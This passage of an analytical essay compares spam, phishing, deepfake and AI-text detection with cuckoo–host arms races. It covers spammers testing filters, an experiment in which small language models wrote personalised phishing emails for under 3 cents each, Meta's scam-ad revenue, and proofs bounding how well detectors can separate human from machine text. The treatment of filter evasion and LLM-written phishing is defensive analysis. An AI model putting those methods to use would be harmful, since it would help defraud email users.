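Providers can also look for attackers' test messages. Darktrace, a security company, describes a fraud against an academic institution in which the attacker had broken into one email account, copied the format of a genuine Siemens invoice and registered a domain with a nearly identical name. Before the real attack, the attacker sent a test email to the compromised account, which set off an alert. A kit that sends many versions of the same message to a few new accounts may produce an even clearer pattern.

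Spammers who test a filter on their own computers leave no such trace. Anyone can download SpamAssassin and run as many messages through it as they like. A provider that keeps its features and cutoffs secret forces spammers to test on its own service, where it can watch them. Makers of AI-text detectors face the problem that Fortune described, since anyone can test text on a public tool. Detectors that show a percentage reveal more than those that give only a yes or no, because users can see whether each small change to a text helped.

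Keeping detection methods secret has drawbacks for honest people. A business whose newsletters keep going to spam would like to know why, and so would a student whose essay a detector has flagged. Any explanation that helps them could also help a spammer or a cheat.

A provider can also delay revealing whether it has classified a message as spam. It might deliver a suspicious message, compare it with other users' mail, and move it to the spam folder several hours later. If each result took a day and each test depended on the last, a search of 30 steps would take a month, and by then the provider could have retrained the filter. Spammers can run several tests at once, so the delay would slow them less than that, and some recipients would read the message before the provider moved it.

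It is hard to mislead a spammer with random false results. If a provider gave the wrong result for one test in five, at random, a spammer could send each test five times, trust the majority, and be wrong only about 6% of the time. The provider would also have to keep the false results away from ordinary users, whose mail would otherwise be misfiled. It would work better to identify the spammer's accounts and consistently deliver everything to their inboxes, so that the spammer believes a blocked campaign is succeeding. This is close to what Plice, Pavlov and Melville wanted, but the provider has to be good at recognising test accounts.

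Against kits like TheMailer, the most useful steps probably make testing expensive or worthless:

- Email services can make new accounts harder to open in bulk, for example by requiring a phone number.
- Filters can rely more on senders, links and the recipient's past contacts, which a chatbot cannot change by rewriting the text.
- Companies that run chatbots can look for customers who ask for the same scam again and again, although criminals can switch to models that they run themselves.

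Providers can also use AI to find new wording before many people report it. Cloudflare, which runs internet security services, uses large language models to find new phrasing in malicious email and feeds it into a smaller, faster model that does the filtering. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) analyses an August 2025 campaign in which attackers used AI to hide malicious code, and reports that attackers' use of AI often leaves new traces that help with detection. But TheMailer removes at least some signs of machine writing, so such traces may not last.

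If the kit itself becomes known, police and courts can act against its sellers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*, reports an operation that led to two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. This works best against services that customers reach over the internet, and copies of a kit that buyers already run on their own computers are harder to shut down.

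### Eggs with individual signatures

A parasitic bird cannot test an egg before laying it. Each female lays one type of egg throughout her life, so she cannot change how her eggs look when a host throws one out. Parasitic eggs come to match the host's more closely only over generations, as females whose eggs are accepted leave more young.

Some hosts make this harder by varying their eggs. The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, is a common host of the cuckoo finch, a brood parasite. Prinia eggs have many patterns of markings, on background colours including white, blue, red and olive. Each female lays only one type, which she can use as a signature to recognise her own eggs. A cuckoo finch egg that matches one prinia's clutch well may therefore look wrong in the next nest.

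The biologists Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens put eggs from other nests into the nests of prinias and related birds in Zambia and recorded which eggs the hosts rejected. They also used models of bird vision to measure how different the eggs would look to the hosts. Prinias were more likely to reject an egg if its colour or pattern differed more from that of their own eggs.

*How to Evade a Coevolving Brood Parasite* (2011) compared three host species. The more varied a species' eggs were, the worse it was at telling similar eggs apart. The paper's simulations suggested that varied eggs and good detection protect hosts about equally well. A host with distinctive eggs can therefore be a mediocre detector and still be about as well protected as a good one.

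*Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) compared prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from one area over 40 years. The colours of both species' eggs had become more diverse. Cuckoo finch eggs were closer in colour to prinia eggs from their own period than to those from another, which suggests that the parasites' eggs were changing in response to their hosts' eggs. The comparison resembles a time-shift experiment, with collected eggs in place of frozen bacteria.

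Individual signatures can defeat even excellent forgeries. The African cuckoo lays in the nests of fork-tailed drongos, and its eggs as a group look almost exactly like drongo eggs, but each drongo's eggs have their own look. In *When Perfection Isn't Enough* (2023), Jess Lund and colleagues moved eggs between drongo nests to imitate parasitism, and from the birds' responses they estimated that drongos reject about 94% of African cuckoo eggs. To avoid rejection, a cuckoo would have to lay in the nest of a drongo whose eggs look like the cuckoo's own.

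Cuckoo finch females often lay more than one egg in the same prinia nest, which probably makes it harder for the prinia to tell which eggs are hers. In an experiment that Stevens, Spottiswoode and the biologist Jolyon Troscianko published in 2013, prinias were less likely to reject foreign eggs when these made up a larger share of the clutch. Spammers could try something similar against a filter that learns from users' reports, by using their own accounts to report spam as good mail.

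Any cuckoo finch can look into a prinia's nest and see the signature pattern on its eggs, but the pattern still works because the finch cannot change its own egg to match. A fraudster who sees a person's signature or hears their voice can copy it, so a private mark protects people only if it stays hidden. The FBI's 2024 notice on AI fraud advises families to agree on a secret word, which a criminal with a perfect copy of a relative's voice would still not know.

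### When everyone uses the same detector

In the fluctuating form of Red Queen dynamics, parasites adapt to the most common type of host and rare types escape. Humans benefit from similar variety in their immune systems. Cells display fragments of a germ's proteins on their surface, and immune cells check them for signs of infection. The genes that determine which fragments a cell displays vary greatly between people. A germ that evolves to avoid detection in one person may therefore be easier to detect in the next, whereas it would avoid detection in everyone if they all had the same versions of these genes.

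A filter used by everyone has the same weakness. Suppose a spammer needs 1,000 tests to find a message that passes a filter. If one filter protects 100 million accounts, those 1,000 tests are enough to reach all of them. If ten unrelated filters protect 10 million accounts each, the spammer needs 10,000 tests to reach the same number of people. Using different filters helps less if they are similar, because a message that passes one will often pass the others. For example, if several email providers built their filters on the same language model, the same hidden text might get spam past all of them.

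Variety also has a drawback, because ten small providers that each see a tenth of the mail would each take longer to notice a new attack than one large provider would. They can make up for some of this delay by sharing examples of spam while keeping their filters different.

A large provider can also vary its filter from user to user by having it learn partly from each person's own mail. An email about an unpaid invoice might then reach the inbox of an accountant who handles invoices every day but go to spam for a retired teacher. Because a spammer's test account has a different filter from the victim's, the spammer's tests are less useful for predicting what the victim will receive, much as a cuckoo finch's success in one nest is a poor guide to its success in the next. However, the accountant is also the person a fraudster with a fake invoice most wants to reach.

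## What each side stands to gain or lose

A fraudster whose message lands in the spam folder loses a fraction of a cent, while a person who believes the message may lose their savings. Potential victims therefore seem to have the stronger reason to improve, so we might expect them to stay ahead. Biologists have made the same argument about predators and prey, and a recent model tests it.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

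In 1979 Dawkins and Krebs argued that natural selection is stronger on rabbits than on foxes, because a rabbit that loses a chase dies while the fox only misses a meal. This life-dinner principle implies that prey should out-evolve their predators. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that a fox that keeps failing will eventually starve, but it may have young first.

Dawkins's book *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) added the opposing rare-enemy principle, under which a species evolves little defence against an enemy it seldom meets. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits die of something else and gain little from being faster, while every fox still has to catch rabbits.

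McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the two principles into one model. It uses these quantities:

- *a* is the number of attacks that each predator makes per unit of time.
- *p* is the proportion of attacks that end in a kill.
- *N*x and *N*y are the numbers of prey and predators.
- *μ*x and *μ*y are the background death rates of prey and predators, from all causes outside this contest.
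- *b* is the predators' sensitivity to starvation. Hunger kills them at the rate *b*/(*ap*), which rises as they catch less.

The predators spread their attacks over all the prey, so predation kills each prey animal at the rate *apN*y/*N*x. The model treats fitness as proportional to expected lifespan, which is 1 divided by the total death rate:

prey lifespan = 1 / (*μ*x + *apN*y/*N*x)

predator lifespan = 1 / (*μ*y + *b*/(*ap*))

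McLean and colleagues measure selection by the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in *p*, downwards for prey and upwards for predators. Selection is stronger on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts, when

*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*y/*N*x) × (*μ*y/*μ*x)

Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half the attacks succeed, and the background death rates are equal. With equal numbers of predators and prey, the threshold for *b* is 0.5², or 0.25. With ten prey for each predator, it falls to 0.025. The last column of the table also assumes that both background death rates are 1.

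| Prey per predator | Selection is stronger on prey if *b* is below | Proportion of prey deaths caused by the predator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

Rearranging the formulas shows that the strength of selection on each side is 1/*p* times the proportion of its deaths caused by losing the contest. Looking at a single encounter is little help in estimating that proportion. If rabbits die only from foxes and foxes die only from hunger, selection on the two is equally strong, whatever the value of *b*.

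Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the condition for the life-dinner principle is often hard to meet. McLean and colleagues also cite food-web research in which animals' traits for finding and eating food evolved faster than the traits that protect them from being eaten.

Both principles favour the cuckoo over the reed warbler. A cuckoo whose eggs are all rejected leaves no young, while a warbler that raises a cuckoo loses one brood and may breed again. Every breeding cuckoo has to fool a host, but by 2012 only about 1% of warbler nests at Wicken Fen held a cuckoo egg.

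Like the cuckoo, fraudsters depend on deception for their livelihood, while most of their targets encounter it only occasionally. Fraud differs in that a fraudster loses almost nothing when one message fails, and a victim can lose far more than a season's work.

### Why a race can settle without a winner

The second model tracks running speed as predators and prey evolve. Speeds vary within each species, with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins each encounter. If the average speeds are equal, half the attacks succeed. If predators are faster on average by one standard deviation, 76% succeed.

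Small improvements matter most when the two species are evenly matched. If one side is three standard deviations ahead, the same gain in speed changes the success rate only about a tenth as much. Selection then weakens on both sides, even the losing one, as it did for the newts whose local snakes had become highly resistant.

The predators' success rate often settles at a stable value between 0 and 1. Both species keep getting faster at the same pace, so the gap between them stays constant. When prey greatly outnumber predators, the predators settle ahead and may succeed almost every time. When the numbers are closer, the prey can be ahead, but in the results their lead never grew large enough to make nearly all attacks fail. Predators that almost always fail are under strong pressure to improve, but prey that almost always lose may not be if encounters are rare.

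The model leaves out the drawbacks of being fast, such as the energy it takes. It also keeps population sizes fixed, although a predator that catches nearly everything would run short of prey. Its result still raises the possibility that neither side wins, and that a steady rate of successful fraud persists for a long time while both the fraud and the defences improve.

### How strict a guard should be

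The rare-enemy principle is about evolution, but rarity also affects what a detector should do once it exists. In 1989 the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve modelled how animals should decide which others to accept, for example as members of their colony. In this model, an animal compares a newcomer with what it expects a colony member to be like and accepts the newcomer if the difference is below a threshold. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets intruders and how harmful it is to accept an intruder or reject a colony member.

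The same reasoning gives a rule for any detector. Rejecting an item is worthwhile when

chance it is forged / chance it is genuine > loss from rejecting a genuine item / loss from accepting a forgery

Suppose accepting a forgery is 100 times as bad as rejecting a genuine item. The guard should then reject anything with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being forged. How suspicious an item has to look to reach that threshold depends on how common forgeries are.

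| Forgeries among all items | How much more common the item's appearance must be among forgeries than among genuine items |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times |

The guard should reject even items that look fairly genuine if one in ten is forged, but accept quite suspicious ones if only one in 100,000 is, although each forgery does the same harm in both cases. Similarly, reed warblers reject more eggs after seeing a cuckoo near the nest.

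Deepfakes are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. Someone who takes 1,000 calls a year from people they know might get one call with a cloned voice every ten years, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Questioning every caller would be tiresome and almost always pointless, so this person sensibly trusts familiar voices and will probably believe the clone. One deepfake in ten years is also too few to learn from, and they can't learn from it at all if they never find out that they were fooled.

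A platform with 100 million such users would carry 10 million cloned calls a year, or about 27,000 a day. The base rate is the same, so the platform has the same difficulty with false alarms. But unlike any single user, it has plenty of examples to train a detector on, can notice when many calls share a feature, and can spread the expense over all its users. These advantages don't guarantee that it will do well.

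People can avoid some of this problem by checking only the calls that are more likely to be fake. Very few calls from relatives are fake, but the proportion is probably much higher among calls that ask for an urgent transfer of money. Asking for a family password only on those calls would be little trouble.

### Spam as a business

A spammer can afford to fail almost every time. Sending spam is profitable when

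delivered share × response rate × profit per response > cost per message

Advertisers who use paper mail face the same calculation with very different numbers. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that a paper mailing costs at least $250 per thousand letters and that 2.15% of recipients respond, so each response costs about $12. Delivering spam cost under $80 per million messages, but nobody had published a careful measurement of the response rate.

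To measure how many people visit the websites advertised in spam and try to buy something, researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the infected machines that passed orders from Storm's operators to the machines that sent the spam, and replaced the spammers' links in those orders with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm was sending the spam anyway, so the researchers could count visitors and would-be buyers without sending any spam of their own or taking anyone's money.

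One campaign, which advertised an online pharmacy, led to 28 attempted purchases from nearly 350 million emails, or about one in 12 million. Earlier researchers had guessed that one response in a million would be enough for a profit, about twelve times the measured rate. Two other campaigns tried to get people to run a program that, in the real version, would have infected their computers. After about 122 million emails, 541 machines ran it, or one per 226,000 emails. People seem to have been much more willing to open a file than to pay.

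If the pharmacy spammer had paid the full $80 per million, the mailing would have cost about $27,800, or nearly $1,000 per sale. Commissions were around 40% to 50%, so the average order would have had to be at least $2,000 to cover that cost. Online pharmacy customers are unlikely to have spent that much.

| Average order | Spammer's commission at 50% | Highest affordable cost per million emails |
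|---|---|---|
| $50 | $25 | $2 |
| $100 | $50 | $4 |
| $200 | $100 | $8 |

Storm's campaign could therefore make money only if delivery cost much less than the retail price, which suggests that the pharmacy spammers had close ties to the botnet's operators. The slides for *Spamalytics* put the experiment at roughly 1.5% of Storm's output over 19 days. If the rest of the botnet did equally well, Storm would have made about 100 sales a day.

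The experiment covered one botnet for a few weeks in 2008, and a different product might have sold better. According to a newspaper investigation that Kanich and colleagues mention, a spammer selling an herbal stimulant in 2003 made one sale per 2,800 messages. Still, the pharmacy figures show that a spammer may be operating close to a loss. If delivery costs $4 per million messages and an average order is $100, a spammer who was breaking even loses money when a filter halves the share of messages delivered.

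Defenders can also reduce spammers' profits after an email is delivered. Kanich and colleagues found that 10% of visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email, so shutting the website early would cut the response rate. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the advertisement to the sale and found that payments ran through a few banks. A spammer can easily buy a new web address but may struggle to find another bank that will handle card payments for fake watches or unlicensed pills. If the bank stops handling these payments, profit per response falls to zero, even for messages that got past every filter.

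This works best against spammers who sell something. A fraudster who asks for cryptocurrency or a direct transfer does not need a merchant's bank, but freezing the account that receives the money can have a similar effect.

### Why better filters can bring more spam

Plice, Pavlov and Melville's prediction that better filters increase the volume of spam depends on how spammers compete. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* compares spammers to fishing crews. Each crew keeps the profit from its own catch but shares the damage to the fish stock with everyone else, so together they take too many fish. Spammers use up readers' attention in the same way. New spammers join while there is a profit to make, and some leave when it disappears, so the average spammer earns almost nothing beyond costs.

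This also means that putting a few spammers out of business should have little lasting effect, since others can take their place. Spam recovered quickly after some of the closures of 2009, which is consistent with this.

The effect on volume depends on how crowded inboxes are. In an invented example, each sale earns $50 and each million messages costs $5 to send, so spammers as a group break even at ten million messages per sale. New spammers keep joining until it takes that many messages to make a sale.

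| Share of spam that the filter lets through | Spam reaching each inbox per day | Sales per million readers per day | Spam sent to each reader per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |

In the first row, readers get so much spam that they ignore nearly all of it. In the second row, a better filter removes much of the spam, and readers look at more of what remains. Sales rise, and spammers send four times as much. In the third row, the filter is so good that most readers see no spam on most days. Little competition between spam messages is left to remove, so sales collapse and spammers send less.

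Plice, Pavlov and Melville's prediction may therefore have been right for the crowded inboxes of the early 2000s and wrong for later years. Kanich and colleagues also thought that filters had made spammers send more, and in 2008 they cited an estimate of over 120 billion spam messages a day. The long fall in spam's share of email after 2009 fits this explanation, but it also had other causes.

### Personalised phishing at three cents a message

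Personalised phishing, or spear phishing, used to take too much work to send in bulk. Barracuda's figures linked it to 66% of data breaches, though it made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment that tested whether AI can do this work on a large scale.

Researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For 4,010 of them, a web search for the email address found public information. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware read up to five web pages about each of these people, wrote a short profile, chose a believable sender, such as a conference organiser or someone who ran a training programme, and wrote an email. The 4,010 emails cost about $120 to produce, or less than 3 cents each,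 and each took about 45 seconds on one graphics processor.

For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write the email. Everyone else received a generic email, either written by GPT-4o or adapted from an earlier training exercise.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
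| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The published figure for the first row is 10.0% because it is the number of clicks divided by the number of emails sent. On either figure, personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones. But personalised emails went only to people with public information about them, while most generic emails went to people without any. About 600 people with public information got generic emails, and their click rates averaged around 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the other. Compared with these people, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. That factor is uncertain because these smaller groups produced only a few dozen clicks.

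More information did not make the emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for those with short or medium ones. When the models had more material, they reused fewer concrete details and drifted from the subject of the profile. People with long profiles also clicked slightly less on generic emails, so they may simply be more careful.

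Several features of the experiment could have lowered the click rates. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and it trains them regularly. The researchers also used small models, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the messages through. When Czybik and colleagues tested the filter on their emails, it flagged only 1 of 3,949, though they note that it could have caught more by looking for the reused sender names.

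A fraudster paying 3 cents per AI-written email would pay about 29 cents per click if every email arrived. At a wage of even $10 an hour, an email written by a person would cost about $1.17, and each click nearly $5. The human-written emails drew clicks more than twice as often, but the AI-written ones cost about one-seventeenth as much per click.

Generic emails are cheaper still. At $80 per million and a 4% click rate, a click costs a fifth of a cent. Personalising emails to the same people costs roughly 50 to 80 cents for each extra click, so it is worthwhile only if a fraudster has a limited list of targets, such as the staff of one organisation, or if filters stop most generic mail.

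The experiment did not measure how many clicks would have led to a theft. The next table shows how much of the mail a filter would have to block to make each kind of phishing unprofitable, assuming that each theft earns $1,127, the average reported loss per phishing complaint to the FBI in 2025.

| Clicks that end in theft | Personalised email, 3 cents each | Generic email, $80 per million |
|---|---|---|
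| 1 in 100 | 97% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 98.2% |

Personalised phishing is easier to make unprofitable because each message costs hundreds of times more. The filter does not have to be nearly as good, but it has to recognise messages it may never have seen, and in the experiment it caught almost none. The figures are rough because the FBI counts only reported losses and the fraudster may keep only part of the money. The 3-cent cost also leaves out email accounts and fake websites, though it will probably fall as AI becomes cheaper.

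Training is meant to change the response rate instead. Employers send fake phishing emails so that staff see phishing more often and get practice that real attacks may not give them. In two exercises at the same university in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. About 4% clicked on the generic emails in the new experiment, which may show that staff had learned, although more people may also have been on holiday. Studies of phishing training have had mixed results, and staff who had learned to spot fake password warnings might still click on an invitation to a conference in their own field.

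### Whether the defender wants to win

A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its own brood. A company that runs an online detector may lose little when a fraudster cheats one of its users, and may earn money from the fraud.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles.

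Meta's systems had flagged many of these advertisers as suspicious, but the company banned an advertiser only if the systems estimated the chance of fraud at 95% or more. By the rule for strictness given earlier, this cutoff is right for a guard who thinks banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. A user who might lose their savings would probably choose a much lower cutoff.

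Meta charged higher advertising prices to suspected fraudsters below the cutoff. This raises the cost per message in the break-even rule, so it should drive out the least profitable scams. Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement that still runs. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the aim was to reduce scams and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

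According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. A November 2024 document estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, which would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

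Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027.

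Reuters described two cases that help separate what Meta could do from what it chose to do. In the first, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned content, including scams, from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always meant the team to be temporary and that its chief executive had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

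The second case was in Taiwan, which required platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam advertisements fell by 96%, though it had also introduced its own AI scanning and a public reporting system. In Meta's tests, verification accounted for a smaller drop, of up to 29%.

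The tests also showed that Meta's system was moving the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Taiwan had made it harder to defraud its own users, but some of the harm moved elsewhere. This resembles a cuckoo abandoning a well-defended host for another species, except that the platform's own software directed the advertisements to the new victims.

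Email providers have less of a conflict of interest than advertising platforms, since spammers do not pay Gmail to deliver their messages and users may leave a service that fills their inboxes with junk. This may partly explain why filters have done so well against bulk spam. The comparison with advertising is not exact, because an advertising platform can lose honest advertisers if it bans too many by mistake.

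Governments can change platforms' incentives by making them pay for scams. One internal analysis estimated that it could cost Meta up to $9.3 billion if Britain and Europe made the company liable for its users' scam losses. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, seeking its profits from scam advertisements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The state also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. When a Reuters reporter placed a test advertisement promising impossible returns, Meta's software offered ten AI-made variations, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

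On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions AI-made images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the maximum would be about $9.9 billion, more than Meta's annual income from the advertisements it considered most likely to be scams.

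## How close a forgery can come to the real thing

If a generator could remove every difference between forged and genuine items, no amount of money or computing power would help a platform detect the forgeries. The strongest theoretical argument favouring generators is that AI text is moving towards that point.

### The limit on any detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can separate human from machine text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far two probability distributions differ. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts.

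| Opening | People | Language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| "Hello" | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| "Dear" | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 percentage points, so TV is half that, 0.2. A detector does best by flagging "Dear", which catches 40% of the model's emails and wrongly flags 20% of people's. The gap between these rates is 20 points, equal to TV, and no rule can make it larger.

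The limit follows in three steps. As before, *d* is the proportion of AI texts caught and *f* is the false positive rate.

1. For any detector and any cutoff, *d* is at most *f* + TV. This is a form of Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics.
2. Plot *d* against *f* for every cutoff. The curve cannot rise above the line *d* = *f* + TV, and *d* cannot exceed 1.
3. The area under the curve is the AUROC, which is also the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human one. The line in step 2 cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot. Its two equal sides measure 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2.

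The AUROC can be no larger than what remains:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | AUROC of the best possible detector | Most AI text it can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.945 to 0.994 | 90% |

The formula gives the upper end of each range. The best detector for a particular pair of distributions may fall short of it, but reaches at least (1 + TV)/2.

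The last column matters most to anyone who has to avoid false accusations. At a TV of 0.5, a detector's AUROC can be as high as 0.875. But a university that tolerates one false accusation per 100 honest essays would still miss about half of the AI-written ones, even with the best possible detector. Catching 90% of them would require a TV of at least 0.89.

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the limit as an error rate. If half of all texts come from AI, the best detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. For a TV of 0.1, that is 45%. Perfect detection is possible only if people never write anything the model might write, but either could write "Thanks, see you on Tuesday".

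### Whether the gap is closing

The limit has been proved, but the claim that total variation distance will keep shrinking is a forecast. Nobody can measure this distance directly for real writing, because even a short message could be written in too many ways to count.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the forecast on two simplified problems. They trained small neural networks to imitate an artificial language in which every text was three words long, so they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks imitated it more closely. They also compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. To simplify the comparison, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at the order of the groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew. This sorting discards most of what a detector could use, so the true distance may be much larger.

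*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives a reason to expect generated text to converge on human text. Training a model to predict human text reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so TV would fall to zero if training drove KL to zero. The paper concludes that detection will be possible only temporarily.

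However, KL adds up over the length of a text. Suppose a model differs from human writing by an average KL of 0.01 per word. For a 10-word message, TV can be at most 0.22. The limit rises to 0.5 at 50 words and 1 at 200 words, and from there it no longer restricts TV. A model can therefore be close to human writing on each word and still be easy to recognise over a page.

Better writing does not necessarily reduce the total variation distance (TV) between a model's text and human text. To match the human distribution, a model would have to vary as people do, including in their mistakes. A chatbot that writes every letter well, in much the same way, might be easier to detect than a worse writer with more variety. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, which is a different aim from writing like a random person.

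A fraudster can avoid some of this difficulty by imitating one person or group instead of everyone. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that their theorem covers this case. Thorat and Caines tested simple versions of this by giving models human texts as examples or training them further on writing from one field. Many existing detectors struggled with the text these models produced.

The formula also gives the minimum TV consistent with a detector's measured AUROC. The detector that scored 0.95 on text from unfamiliar models implies a TV of at least 0.68 between the human and AI texts in that test. It scored 0.75 on paraphrased text, so the minimum there is 0.29. The true TV could have been greater in both tests, since a better detector might have scored higher.

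TV also varies between groups of writers. Suppose it is 0.9 between AI text and the essays of one group of students, but 0.5 for a second group that writes more formal English. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 30% of the second group's work, while it might flag none of the first group's. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) examines such limits and notes that a detector's designers can sample AI output more easily than they can collect every kind of student's writing.

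### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the limit but thought it too pessimistic for cases in which a detector has more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Unless the human and AI distributions are identical, the TV between large collections of independent texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. Their result puts the number of texts needed roughly in proportion to

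(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − *A*))

where TV is the distance for a single text and *A* is the AUROC that the detector should reach.

Suppose that 55% of a model's posts end with a question, compared with 45% of people's. For a single post, TV is 0.1 and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 independent posts, a detector that counts the questions is wrong about 16% of the time. The next table shows how many posts this detector needs to cut its error rate to 1%.

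| Posts ending in a question, model and people | TV for one post | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.2 | 130 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.1 | 540 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 0.01 | 54,000 |

Each time the gap halves, the detector needs about four times as many posts. Some differences of the same size take fewer posts to detect. If 10% of the model's posts contained a phrase that people never use, the total variation distance (TV) would again be 0.1, but 38 posts would be enough.

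Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple word-counting detector reached an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two from the same source. In theory, if a detector's scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. The single-text detector was probably far from the best possible, so the extra text may not explain the whole improvement. Detection fell by about 15% when a paraphrasing program rewrote the AI text, but longer texts still helped. The generators were models such as GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, all now old.

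The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but sentences on one topic usually are not. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues covers one kind of dependence, under which detection requires more text. By a standard rule from survey statistics, if 100 sentences come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. *Who Wrote This?* notes that extra text cannot make the best detector worse, but that this alone does not guarantee its error will fall to zero.

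A harder problem is that posts by one person are not independent samples of human writing in general. Someone who ends 55% of their posts with a question has the same habit as the model in the example, so reading 10,000 of their posts would only make the detector more certain, wrongly, that a model wrote them.

The texts also have to come from a single source. A student may write one paragraph and have a chatbot write the next. A fraudster can use a new address for every message, so the provider may not know which messages belong together. The target of a spear-phishing attack may have only one email to judge. More text therefore helps most against bot accounts and in long conversations, and least against a single targeted message.

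### When a forger has to match every trait

A detector has more chances to find a difference when it examines more posts or more traits of a single item. Biologists have studied a similar effect in contests between parasites and hosts.

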